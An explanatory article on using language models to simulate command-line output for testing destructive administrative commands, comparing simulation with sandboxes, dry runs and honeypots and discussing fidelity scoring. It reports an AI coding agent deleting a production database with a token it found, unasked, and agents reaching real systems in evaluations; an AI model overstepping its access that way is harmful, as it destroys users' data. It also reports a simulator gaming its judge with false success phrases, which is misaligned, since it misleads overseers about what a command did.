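# Using language models to simulate a command line for testing risky administrative actions

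## What it means to simulate a command line

A command line lets a user operate a computer by typing. The user enters a line of text, and the computer acts on it, prints a reply and waits for the next line. A program called the shell reads each command and has the operating system carry it out. In a simulated shell, a language model reads the command and predicts what a real system would have printed or changed, without executing it.

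Simulation is appealing for a command that wipes a disk, because a language model can predict the damage without causing it. But the prediction can be wrong, and understanding where errors can arise requires knowing what a command does when it runs on a real machine, which includes much more than printing text.

### What a command does

*What is a shell?*, a page of GNU's manual for Bash, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. Bash is the usual shell on Linux, the operating system of most servers. Users can type commands one at a time or save them in a file that they can then run as a single command. Administrators do both, so a mistake may run once or be repeated every time a scheduled file runs.

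A command normally begins with the name of a program, followed by arguments that tell the program what to work on and how. In `rm -r old`, the program is `rm` (remove), `old` is the directory to remove, and `-r` tells `rm` to also remove everything inside it.

Suppose a directory holds a single file, `report.txt`, and a user types four commands:

| Command | Printed output | Exit status | Change on the system |
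|---|---|---|---|
| `touch notes.txt` | none | 0 | an empty file called `notes.txt` appears |
| `chmod 600 notes.txt` | none | 0 | only the file's owner may now read or write it |
| `rm notes.txt` | none | 0 | the file is gone |
| `ls` | `report.txt` | 0 | none |

`ls` prints its list to a channel called standard output. Error messages go to a separate channel, standard error. If the user typed `rm notes.txt` a second time, the message that no such file exists would go there. Both channels usually appear on the same screen, so a person hardly notices the difference, but a script can separate them. Each command also returns a number when it finishes, called the exit status, which is 0 for success and anything else for some kind of failure. Scripts often continue or stop based on that number alone.

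The system state is everything that affects what a command does, including files and their permissions, variables (named settings that the shell keeps), installed programs and the identity of the user. If the second command in the example had been `chmod 400`, which removes the owner's right to write to the file, the third command, `rm`, would have asked the user to confirm the removal of a write-protected file. If the user had been logged in as the administrator, `rm` would have skipped the question. On Linux, the administrator account is called root, and it can read and delete other people's files, reformat disks and change network rules. Other users can run a single command with those rights by putting `sudo` in front of it, if the system's settings allow them to.

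Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, put all this in one line of notation. For a command *s* in a system context *x*, the result of execution is

$$E_x(s) = (\text{stdout},\ \text{stderr},\ \text{exit},\ \text{patch})$$

The first three parts are the two printed channels and the exit status. The fourth, the patch, is a structured list of what changed on the system. Together they make up the command's execution record. The patch is included because later commands may depend on changes that were never printed. Three of the four commands in the table print nothing, so a simulator could get their text exactly right by returning a blank line each time and still lose track of the deletion. The error would first become visible when a listing included `notes.txt`. Studies of fidelity (how closely a simulated execution record matches the real one) therefore have to compare more than the printed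 text.

### Commands that are hard to take back

A high-risk administrative action is a command that can destroy data, lock people out or remove a protection on a system someone depends on, and that the operator cannot simply reverse with another command. The standard examples are routine to type and are hard to undo for different reasons.

Recursive deletion with `rm -r` does not move files to a recycle bin. According to the GNU manual page for `rm`, someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of a deleted file's contents, but that is not a reliable way to restore files. Formatting a disk with a command such as `mkfs` writes a new, empty filesystem over the old one, which destroys the record of where each file was stored. A recursive permission change leaves the files' contents intact, but it can give ten thousand files with many different settings the same one, and the system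 keeps no record of the old settings. A firewall change can usually be reversed with the opposite command, but an administrator who is working remotely and blocks the port that carries the connection can no longer send that command. In a database, `DROP TABLE` removes a table and all its rows, and once the database has committed the change, restoring them requires a backup.

People have always made these mistakes, but the command now comes more often from an agent, a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. On the night of 26 February 2026, an agent erased the live infrastructure of an online course platform. The platform's owner, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, published the timeline as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Nolan (2026) spoke to him and covered the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s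 entire database*.

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and had left the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude had advised him to keep the new site's setup separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had just changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build all of it again.

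Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked the folder without his noticing, so the state file in use now described the real course platform. The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run the command.

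The command deleted the database, the private network around it, the load balancers and the automated snapshots meant as backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS support eventually found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the last safety check. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself.

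Before the old folder arrived, `terraform destroy` would have removed some surplus resources. Afterwards, the same command used a different state file and removed the platform. The case is useful here because nobody could have predicted which would happen from the text of the command alone.

Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on the service that receives the command. The command-line tool of the cloud provider Akamai deletes a storage volume with `linode-cli volumes delete` followed by the volume's number, and Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the action "cannot be undone". At Railway, another hosting company, users who deleted a volume through the website for a time had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions requested through its programming interface took effect immediately. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that in April 2026 the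 coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used one such request to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

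PocketOS's founder said the backups were deleted too, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and the company did recover the data. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

### How a language model writes the reply

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, how likely that piece is to come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. To get a simulated shell, a user puts three things into the text: instructions to behave as a terminal, the session so far, and the new command. What the model produces is a draw from

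$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{earlier session},\ \text{new command})$$

Unlike $E_x(s)$ above, this does not include the system context *x*, except to the extent that somebody has written it into the instructions or earlier replies happen to mention it.

In the four-command session, the text contains the lines that create and delete `notes.txt` before the user types `ls`, so a capable model will most likely leave that file out of the listing. If the text hasn't mentioned `report.txt`, the model has no record of it and will print names that directories typically contain, or none. A second attempt may produce different names. The simulated files exist only in the text. If a long session exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, and the software cuts the early lines, the model loses its record of any files mentioned only in those lines.

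Similarly, a model that had seen only the conversation about duplicates would quite plausibly have answered Grigorev's `terraform destroy` with a list of deleted duplicates. It would have needed the contents of the state file to predict the real outcome.

The model learns in training what terminals generally print. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* supposes that ChatGPT's training data included extracts from Linux manuals and logs of real shell sessions, which is a plausible guess. Developers can improve this knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of one kind, such as commands paired with their true output. How much a model can learn depends partly on its parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training. Models with more parameters are usually more capable but need more powerful hardware.

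An isolated environment can look the same to the user as a simulated command line, but it is a real system separated from others, such as a virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software) or a container (a lighter arrangement that shares the host's operating system core). Commands typed there run, so `rm -r` deletes real, though expendable, files, and the output comes from the system itself. People call both arrangements "simulated", but they fail in different ways. Code in an isolated environment may escape it. A simulated shell runs no code that could escape, but it can give a false reply that looks true.

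### Degrave's demonstration

The idea became widely known in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, told the chatbot to act as a Linux terminal and answer each command with only the terminal's output, inside a code block. His first command was `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory.

Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) describes how Degrave used ChatGPT to simulate listing directories, creating a file, writing text to it and reading the text back. He then tried shell scripts and Docker, a program that runs containers, and the replies still looked right. Willison (2022), in a short link post that shares the title of Degrave's article, *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, called the results "surprisingly realistic". He also noted that by the end of the session Degrave was using `curl`, a program that sends requests to web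 addresses, to query an imagined version of ChatGPT from inside the imagined machine, and the model was inventing the answers.

Willison's word for the simulation, "hallucinate", is more accurate than Hackaday's description of the model running code and of access to a complete virtual machine. In his session, Degrave entered a very inefficient program for finding the first ten prime numbers. His own computer took about 30 seconds to run it, while ChatGPT gave its answer in about 10. The first ten primes appear in many texts, so a model can print them without doing the program's calculations.

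The session was a weak test of accuracy because ChatGPT could hardly fail it. Degrave had not described a particular computer, so ChatGPT made one up, and there was no real directory to check its listing against. About the only way a reply could be wrong was by contradicting an earlier reply or general knowledge. Degrave did not run the same commands on a real machine with the same files and count the differences. He also did not ask for exit statuses or repeat the session to see whether the answers stayed the same.

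An invented machine is good enough for some purposes. One is a honeypot, a decoy system that its owner wants intruders to attack so that the owner can watch what they do. Invented files can work there because intruders don't know what files to expect. Ragsdale and Boppana observe that earlier model-based shells mostly aimed at plausible or engaging interaction, and much less at predicting the exact output and state changes of one specific system. An administrator who wants to know what `rm -r` would remove from the company's file server needs an exact prediction for that server in its current state.

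## Choosing between a simulated command line and an isolated real one

An administrator who wants to know what `rm -r` would remove from a file server can ask a language model to predict the result, or run the command on a copy of the server and see what is left. The copy gives a result from a real system, so choosing the prediction needs a reason. Ragsdale and Boppana suggest simulation for settings where running a command is "unsafe, costly, or undesirable". *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a language world model, which is a language model that predicts an environment's next response to an agent's action. The team built it to cover more kinds of environment than anyone could set up for real and to control what happens in them, and says that lower cost was not the motive.

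The kind of simulator needed depends on the aim. Someone worried about what a command would do to a particular server needs a prediction that matches that server. If the aim is to produce thousands of varied test environments, they can be invented, as long as they behave like real systems and stay consistent.

### Honeypots

The first sustained use of simulated shells was as decoys for intruders, known as honeypots. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots that use language models, traces decoys in general back to at least the 1980s and describes a trade-off their owners have always faced. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few services. It is cheap and carries little risk, but a skilled intruder soon recognises it. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system, which is far more convincing, but an intruder who takes it over can use it to attack other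 machines.

Cowrie, a popular open-source honeypot, runs by default as a rule-based emulator, a Python program with hand-written code for some commands and stored text for simpler ones. Its fake file system resembles an installation of Debian 5.0, a version of Linux from 2009. Only a few small files, such as the list of users in `/etc/passwd`, have any contents. An intruder can add and remove files. In proxy mode, Cowrie instead passes the intruder's connection to another system, which may be one of a pool of virtual machines, and records what happens.

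Fixed replies are easy to recognise. Bridges and colleagues cite Morishita and others, who wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and used them to find over 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

In *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*, McKee and Noever (2023) proposed using ChatGPT to write a honeypot's replies, and Bridges and colleagues think they were probably the first to do so. McKee and Noever gave ChatGPT much the same instruction as Degrave had, and tried ten tasks that ranged from listing directories on three operating systems to mapping a network. The honeypot's owner would only have to call the model through its API and would not have to install a system. McKee and Noever judged the replies themselves and did not test them on real intruders.

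Cowrie now has an experimental mode of this kind. According to Cowrie's *Using the LLM Backend*, the software sends each command to a model along with the previous ten, replies take one to three seconds, and the model may lose track of the file system. An intruder who creates a file and looks for it a dozen commands later may find it missing.

The safety argument for simulation is that it runs no code that could escape. Ragsdale and Boppana name such escapes as a danger of real execution but do not quantify the risk. The concern now extends to AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed evaluations in which agents had reached real systems, OpenAI in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic in a statement that Anadolu Agency reported in July.

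But an intruder can also exploit the lack of execution by telling the honeypot to download a file from a server they control, then checking whether the request arrived. A purely simulated shell never sends one. Cowrie's rule-based mode does fetch files that an intruder requests with `wget` or `curl`, and it keeps them for the owner to study. Using a model also adds a new weakness, because an intruder can overload the honeypot or run up the owner's bill by flooding it with commands.

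Bridges and colleagues conclude that most automated scripts are too simple to justify the expense of a model-based honeypot, and that a model alone won't convince skilled people because they notice too much. They recommend aiming these honeypots at attacking agents instead. In a three-week trial they review, intruders entered about twice as many commands in the best model-based honeypot as in Cowrie, excluding mere scans, which is some evidence that the extra realism matters. *ReconPotBench* (2026) describes the open question as whether such a honeypot remains believable as the intruder keeps interacting with it.

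### Uncopied systems, lasting damage and rare faults

*Qwen-AgentWorld* lists proprietary systems among the settings where real execution is infeasible. A company may not own the software its agent will use, or may run it only in production, with customers' data inside. However, the Qwen team found that its simulations got worse without a sufficiently detailed description of the starting state, and for a real system that description has to come from the same system that couldn't be copied. A description is smaller than a copy and can leave out the customers' data, but whoever writes it must know beforehand which details will matter, as the state file did in Grigorev's case.

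In other cases a copy is possible but nobody has made one. *TClone* (2026) observes that agents usually work in clean sandboxes or in workspaces made for one task. It presents a way to branch a person's live workspace quickly, so an agent can try something there and roll it back.

Ragsdale and Boppana's method suggests that irreversible commands don't necessarily need to be simulated. To collect training data, they ran commands for real in 200 microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly and use little memory. Each microVM had one processor core and 256 MB of memory, and four servers were enough to run all 200. The commands included `rm`, `dd` (which can overwrite a whole disk) and `shred` (which overwrites files to make recovery harder). After each command, they returned the microVM to a snapshot, a saved copy of its earlier state, which restored even shredded files.

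A snapshot can't reverse anything that happened outside the machine. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes fast checkpoints and rollback for agents, acknowledges that its rollback doesn't undo remote effects. Undoing a write to a remote database, for instance, requires support from the service, such as a second operation that cancels the first. A sent email is even harder to undo. A simulator has an advantage here because the model can imitate the remote service as well as the local machine.

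Programmers have long written fake services by hand for the same purpose, but each one takes time. The Qwen team expanded a small pool of real agent sessions into 4,000 simulated environments by varying the files, accounts and tasks, which is much faster than building 4,000 real ones. But the team trained its simulator on more than 10 million recorded sessions from real environments. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, similarly drew on 18.7 million outputs from commands that had run. Somebody has to build the real environments first, and that effort is worthwhile only if the simulator then replaces many more.

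The Qwen team can also specify a fault in a sentence or two. One prompt for its simulated terminal describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large Python package finishes downloading and then fails to install for lack of room. The prompt includes the error message and requires the disk to look full afterwards. Elsewhere, the same prompt gives the free space as 41 GB. A real machine could not have both, so the model has to work around the contradiction.

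A tester could easily produce this fault on a virtual machine with a small disk. Writing faults into a prompt is more useful for services that the tester does not control, such as one that returns occasional errors or completes only half of a batch. Because the prompt's author chooses the simulated fault, the test can show how an agent handles it but provides no evidence that a real system would fail that way.

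### Running the command without keeping the result

A container or a virtual machine is the natural choice for finding out what a command does on a system similar to the one in question. Containers start quickly, but they share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), and a flaw in it may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is the usual choice for untrusted code. Both give a true result for the system inside them, but that result may not hold for the original system if the two have different permissions or program versions.

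Some programs have a dry-run option that lists what they would do without doing it. `rsync --dry-run` lists the files that the copying tool would transfer or delete. On Debian and Ubuntu, `apt-get -s` lists the packages that an upgrade would install or remove, and `terraform plan` lists the cloud resources that Terraform would create, change or destroy. These options don't require a copy of the system because they read the real one. In Grigorev's case, `terraform plan -destroy` would have read the old state file and listed the course platform's database among the resources to be destroyed.

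A programmer has to write the dry run separately for each program, and many programs don't have one. `find`, for example, can delete every file that matches a pattern but has no dry-run option. A dry run may also skip steps that matter. `apt-get -s` does not run the installation scripts inside the packages, so it gives no warning if one of them will fail.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a tool that previews any program's changes by actually running it. The user types `try` in front of the command. The program can read the real files, but an overlay file system redirects everything it writes to a separate directory. If the program deletes a file, the overlay leaves the real file in place and puts a marker in that directory that hides the file from the program. When the program finishes, `try` lists the changes, and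 the user can apply all, some or none of them.

One of their examples is a script that a language model wrote to clean up its own directory. When a user runs it from certain places, the script fails to identify that directory, ends up with an empty path and deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the user sees a list of pending deletions, beginning with `/home` and `/etc`, and can discard them.

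Lamprou and colleagues also compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five programs. The reports matched except in two cases. `try` reported a renamed file as one deletion and one creation, and during a dry run `rsync` left out of its log file effects that `try` captured. The built-in dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average and `try` took 0.26. Cowrie's model takes one to three seconds to reply, so a simulated shell may well be slower than running a short command for real.

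Mbox, a tool that predates AI agents, let users examine a program's file changes and commit only the ones they wanted, according to MIT CSAIL. Recent work adapts this to agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and the agent cannot commit them itself. *NaSh* (2025) instead proposes letting shell commands change files immediately and keeping the old versions so the user can undo the changes.

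All of these tools mainly deal with files. *ShellVis* (2026), which uses the same technique to show what each line of a script does, does not restrict network requests. `try` has an option to disable the network, but commands that need a remote service will then fail. Its repository page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns users not to run commands with it that they don't already trust. `try` can also misreport what a command would do to local files. Inside it, a program appears to run as root and can ignore write protection on the user's own files, so `rm` would delete a protected file without its usual confirmation prompt.

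The options compare as follows:

| Option | Does the command really run? | Does it need a copy of the system? | Can it fake outside services? | Can its answer be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes, on the host's kernel | Yes | Only if someone builds the fakes | Yes, where the copy differs from the original |
| MicroVM with snapshots | Yes, on its own kernel | Yes | Only if someone builds the fakes | Yes, where the copy differs from the original |
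| Dry-run option | Only the part that works out the changes | No | No, and it may contact the real ones | Yes, if it skips a step or the system changes afterwards |
| Overlay (`try`) | Yes | No | No, and it contacts the real ones unless the user disables the network | Yes, mostly about permissions and devices |
| Rule-based emulator (Cowrie) | No, apart from downloads | No, it has an invented system | A few, with prepared replies | Yes, for any real machine |
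| Simulated shell | No | No, but an exact prediction needs a detailed description | Yes | Yes, and the error may look plausible |

### Resizing a partition on a database server

Suppose a database server has a 500 GB disk, `/dev/sdb`, with one partition. The database takes up 180 GB, and the administrator wants to shrink the partition to 300 GB to make room for another. The partition table stores where the partition ends, and the file system inside the partition stores its own size, so the administrator has to update both. With ext4, a common Linux file system, the safe order is to stop the database, unmount the file system, shrink it with `resize2fs` and only then shrink the partition.

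An agent stops the database and unmounts the file system, then proposes `parted /dev/sdb resizepart 1 300GB` without first shrinking the file system with `resize2fs`. On the real server, `parted` would warn that shrinking a partition can lose data and, once someone had confirmed, would write the new partition table with almost no further output. The file system would still record a size of 500 GB, which is larger than the partition, so Linux would not mount it. The administrator could rescue the data by restoring the old boundary, provided nothing had written to the freed space.

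An ordinary container can't safely test this command. Containers have no access to the host's disks by default, so `parted` would not find `/dev/sdb`. If the administrator granted that access, the command would change the production disk.

A virtual machine can have its own 500 GB disk but use much less real storage, because most of the disk can stay empty. The administrator creates the same partition and file system, adds some test files, takes a snapshot and runs the agent's command. The next attempt to mount the file system fails, as it would on the server. The administrator can then restore the snapshot and try again with `resize2fs` at the right step. This test would not show how long `resize2fs` takes with the real data, which affects how long the database would be offline. To measure that, the administrator needs a full copy of the database, perhaps from a backup, and must keep the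 copy from contacting the outside services that the original uses.

`parted` has no dry run. The partitioning tool `sfdisk` has a `--no-act` option, which does everything except write to the disk. It would print a correct new partition table, but it doesn't compare that table with the size of the file system, so the plan would look fine. `resize2fs -P` estimates the smallest size to which the file system can shrink, which is useful to know beforehand, but an administrator who thought of running it would probably have noticed the missing step already.

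`try` doesn't help either. It gives a program a few harmless device files, such as `/dev/null`, but Lamprou and colleagues list physical devices among its limitations. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a similar branching file system for agents, which does not support device files in a branch and cannot roll back what a program writes to a device. In its rule-based mode, Cowrie would answer that the command does not exist unless the owner had prepared a reply for `parted`, and that reply would describe Cowrie's invented disk.

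A simulated shell would reply within seconds. Given the sizes of the disk, partition and file system in the prompt, a capable model might well predict the warning from `parted`. It might also predict the failed mount, if someone thought to enter the mount command next. But the correct output of the agent's command is a general warning followed by almost nothing, so a model could reproduce it exactly without showing that the database would not start again. Training on Ragsdale and Boppana's data would not solve this problem, because their 86 commands include `df` and `lsblk`, which report on disks, but no partitioning tool. For this job, the administrator should rehearse the whole procedure in a virtual machine and make a backup before changing the server.

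## Measuring how closely a simulation matches a real system

A command's text output can be correct even when its outcome is wrong, as with `parted`, so a fidelity test has to cover the whole execution record. It also needs a real system for comparison, which Degrave's session lacked.

### Recording what the real system does

The tester starts with a real machine that they can reset to the same state, usually a virtual machine with a snapshot. For each test command, they record the system state, run the command, save the printed output, error messages and exit status, and record the state again to see what changed. They then restore the snapshot, so that a file deleted in one test is back for the next. The tester gives the simulator the same commands and a description of the same starting state, and compares its predictions with the records. Without that description, the simulator's errors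 would mostly come from not knowing the starting state.

Ragsdale and Boppana used 357 commands from honeypot logs as their test set. Their software compared the working directory, the contents of directories, environment variables, the user's groups, shell options, resource limits and firewall rules before and after each command. It recorded every difference as an addition, a replacement, a removal or a move, so `rm notes.txt` produces one removal. The record omits changes to anything else, such as running processes, so a command that stopped a database service might appear to have changed nothing.

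The test commands came from intruders, whose aims differ from those of administrators, so a good average score on them is weak evidence that the simulation would match a real system on `mkfs` or `DROP TABLE`.

Real systems don't always give the same answer twice. `date` prints a new time and `ps`, which lists running programs, prints new process numbers. To find out how much a command's output varies, a tester can run it several times from the same snapshot. Ragsdale and Boppana did this when they wanted to know whether leaving out an argument changed a command's result. They ran the command three times, computed the similarity of each pair of outputs, and set a threshold of

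$$\beta = \min(0.95,\ \mu - 2\sigma)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those similarities and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. They treated two results as the same if the outputs were more similar than $\beta$ and the exit statuses and state changes matched.

A tester could apply the same rule to a simulator, since it would be unfair to fail a prediction that is as close to the real output as the real outputs are to each other. But the cap of 0.95 is generous for long outputs. If a 1,000-character listing never varies, a prediction could get 49 characters wrong and still pass.

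### Three scores and a silent deletion

The strictest score is exact match, the share of test commands for which the predicted record is identical to the real one. For *n* commands,

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{E}_i = E_i]$$

where $E_i$ is the real record, $\hat{E}_i$ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Ragsdale and Boppana recorded exit statuses but scored the predictions only on printed output and state changes, with standard output and standard error merged into one text. A simulator that reported success every time would have lost no marks for it, although a script that relies on the exit status would carry on after a failure.

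Output similarity gives partial credit. If $y$ is the real output and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one,

$$\text{output similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(y, \hat{y})}{\max(|y|,\ |\hat{y}|,\ 1)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the output in characters, and $d$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If a directory contains `report.txt` and the simulator lists `reports.txt`, the distance is 1 and the longer text has 11 characters, so the similarity is 0.91. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when both outputs are empty. In their 2026 paper on output templates, Ragsdale and Boppana give two empty outputs the full score of 1.

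State-change overlap compares the list of real changes, $R$, with the list of predicted changes, $P$:

$$\text{state-change overlap} = \frac{|R \cap P|}{|R \cup P|}$$

The score is the number of changes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard similarity. If both lists are empty, as when the model correctly predicts that `ls` changes nothing, the formula gives 0 divided by 0 and the tester has to choose a score, most naturally 1.

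Suppose that `rm *.log` deletes four files and prints nothing. The simulator also prints nothing, but its list of changes may be right or wrong:

| Predicted deletions | Output similarity | State-change overlap | Share of the real deletions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four files | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 25% |
| All four files | 1 | 4/4 = 1 | 100% |
| All four files and twelve others | 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 100% |
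| Four other files | 1 | 0/8 = 0 | 0% |

Output similarity can't distinguish predictions that contain the same text but different state changes. This is a serious weakness, because destructive commands are often silent when they succeed. `rm`, `shred` and `truncate` normally print nothing, nor does `mv` when it overwrites an existing file. In Ragsdale and Boppana's test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored almost the same on output similarity (0.58 and 0.59) but very differently on state-change overlap (0.16 and 0.57).

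State-change overlap gives the same score, 0.25, to the simulator that missed three deletions and the one that invented twelve. The first error is more dangerous because it might lead an administrator to run a command that destroys more than they expect, while the second would probably make them check again. A tester should therefore also report recall, the share of real changes that the simulator predicted, which is in the last column of the table. Recall still weights all changes equally, so missing the deletion of a temporary file lowers recall as much as missing the deletion of a database.

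Averages can hide this kind of failure. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model trained to simulate text games predicted the next state correctly in 73.57% of cases where the player's action changed nothing, but in only 33.14% of cases where it changed something. The overall figure was 57.01%, which implies that about 59% of the test actions changed nothing. If that share had been 90%, the same model would have scored about 70% overall. A command-line test full of commands like `ls` and `pwd`, which change nothing, could overstate a simulator's accuracy in the same way, so commands that change the system need a separate score.

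### When the numbers matter

Many numbers in terminal output are incidental. A simulator can't predict which process number the real system will assign next, for example, so penalising a wrong guess would be pointless. Ragsdale and Boppana's software, ShIOEnv, therefore replaces each distinct number with its own marker before scoring. The first number in the output becomes the first marker, the next different number becomes the second, and so on. A repeated number gets the same marker each time, so a simulator still has to repeat a process number where the real system does. ShIOEnv also evens out differences in spacing.

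This works badly for output in which the numbers are the answer. `df` reports how full each disk is. Here is one line of its output, with N1, N2 and so on standing for the markers:

| | As printed | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Real | `/dev/sdb1 500G 485G 15G 97% /data` | `/dev/sdbN1 N2G N3G N4G N5% /data` |
| Predicted | `/dev/sdb1 500G 85G 415G 17% /data` | `/dev/sdbN1 N2G N3G N4G N5% /data` |

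The real disk is 97% full and the simulated one is 17% full, but replacing the numbers before comparison makes the two lines identical, so the prediction gets full marks. An administrator who wants to put a 50 GB backup on that disk needs to know how full it really is.

Keeping the numbers would hardly help. The two printed lines are 33 characters long and differ by only three single-character edits, so their similarity is 0.91, the same score as for the extra "s" in `reports.txt`. Ragsdale and Boppana's 2026 paper also uses two other common text scores with the same limitation, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. Both compare words instead of characters, and the paper acknowledges that none of its scores measures whether two outputs mean the same thing or whether the shell's state is consistent.

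A better test compares only the values that a decision depends on. Free disk space might need to be accurate to within a few percent, while a file's owner and permissions would have to match exactly. Ragsdale and Boppana recommend "checks of consequential fields" for future work, but someone has to decide which fields are consequential for each command.

Replacing numbers may also affect the comparison of state changes, because ShIOEnv treats them the same way before computing the overlap. If the rule covers digits in file names, deleting `backup1` and deleting `backup2` count as the same change.

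### Grading by a language model

Comparing simulated and real output character by character penalises harmless differences and can miss serious ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* instead uses a language model to grade each prediction. Its test set, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment, and about 354 of them (16.3%) are terminal sessions.

The terminal samples come from Terminal-Bench, a public collection of command-line tasks for agents. The team had Claude models carry out the tasks in real environments and recorded every command and reply. They took the first turn, the last turn and three in between from each session, then kept a random half of all the samples. The first turn tests the simulator with no history, and the last tests it with the history of the whole session. For each sample, the simulator is given the recorded session up to that point and the agent's next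 command, and predicts the reply.

The judge, GPT-5.2, compares that prediction with the real reply. It gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions, and the team rescales the average to a range of 0 to 100:

- **Format:** whether the prompt, layout and line breaks follow the real terminal's conventions.
- **Factuality:** whether the stated facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether the reply fits what happened earlier in the session.
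- **Realism:** whether commands behave as they do on the real system.
- **Quality:** whether the reply is complete and free of padding.

The judge doesn't require every detail to match. Its instructions divide the content into three classes:

| Class of content | Examples | What the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The output of `echo`, a file written earlier in the session, the result of a calculation | An exact match |
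| Already in the environment | The listing of an existing directory, the contents of an existing file, version numbers | The right format and plausible content |
| Runtime metadata | Times, process numbers, memory addresses | The right format and a plausible range |

The second rule is reasonable for comparing general-purpose simulators, which have no access to the machine's files. But it makes the score a poor guide for an administrator who wants to preview `rm -r` on a particular server, because the administrator needs to know which files are there. Under these instructions, a simulator can invent a plausible directory listing without losing marks.

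To check how much the choice of judge mattered, the team had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each score the same models. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, so a score of 58 is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. But the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 would be an identical order. All three gave the simulators their highest scores for format and consistency and their lowest for factuality, even though they accepted plausible guesses about existing files.

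This agreement makes the rankings more reliable, but it doesn't show that the judges were measuring the right thing, because they all compared the predictions with the same real replies under the same rules. When the team instead used programs to check specific points, such as whether a command that should fail did fail, some rankings changed. On terminal samples, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored higher than GPT-5.4 under the judge but lower in the program checks. The Qwen team's training improved its own models' results under both methods.

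A simulator can also learn to exploit a judge. The Qwen team used a similar scoring scheme as a reward during training, and the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on program checks, required exact matches for deterministic content, and gave the judge only the predicted reply, without the model's reasoning. Such a phrase would be harmful to someone previewing a risky command, because it falsely reports that the command worked.

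### Fidelity and believability

The Qwen team also tried a reward based on whether a judge accepted a prediction as possible output from a real environment, but training barely progressed. When the prediction was almost identical to the real reply, the judge's choice between them was nearly random.

That reward was meant to measure believability, which is whether an observer takes the reply for a real one, rather than fidelity. Honeypot studies with human testers also mostly measure believability, which suits their purpose. Bridges and colleagues list several, with 4 to 89 participants. In the smallest, four experts compared the honeypot with a real server. This is closer to a test of fidelity, but it still depends on what the experts happened to notice.

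In *SBASH* (2025), a typical example, nine people with a background in computer science used a simulated shell for five minutes and rated its realism from 1 to 5. Four of them called themselves beginners. Their written comments mentioned the arrow keys, tab completion and the speed of the replies, and one person thought the speed could reveal that the shell was a honeypot. An intruder may well notice such things, but they have no bearing on how many files `rm *.log` would delete.

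A simulation can be believable without matching any real machine, and accurate without being believable. For example, a simulation that takes thirty seconds to predict a command's output exactly would make an intruder suspicious, but most administrators would gladly wait.

*ReconPotBench* tries to measure both how closely replies match the output of a real host and whether the accumulated output would help an attacker decide what to probe next. The second measure is specific to honeypots. The equivalent for an administrator would be whether the output leads to the right decision about running the command.

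### Errors over a whole session

Most of these scores apply to one reply at a time, but a session may contain dozens of commands. If a simulator gets each reply right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* replies in a row are right is $p^n$. At 95% per reply, the chance of 20 correct replies in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

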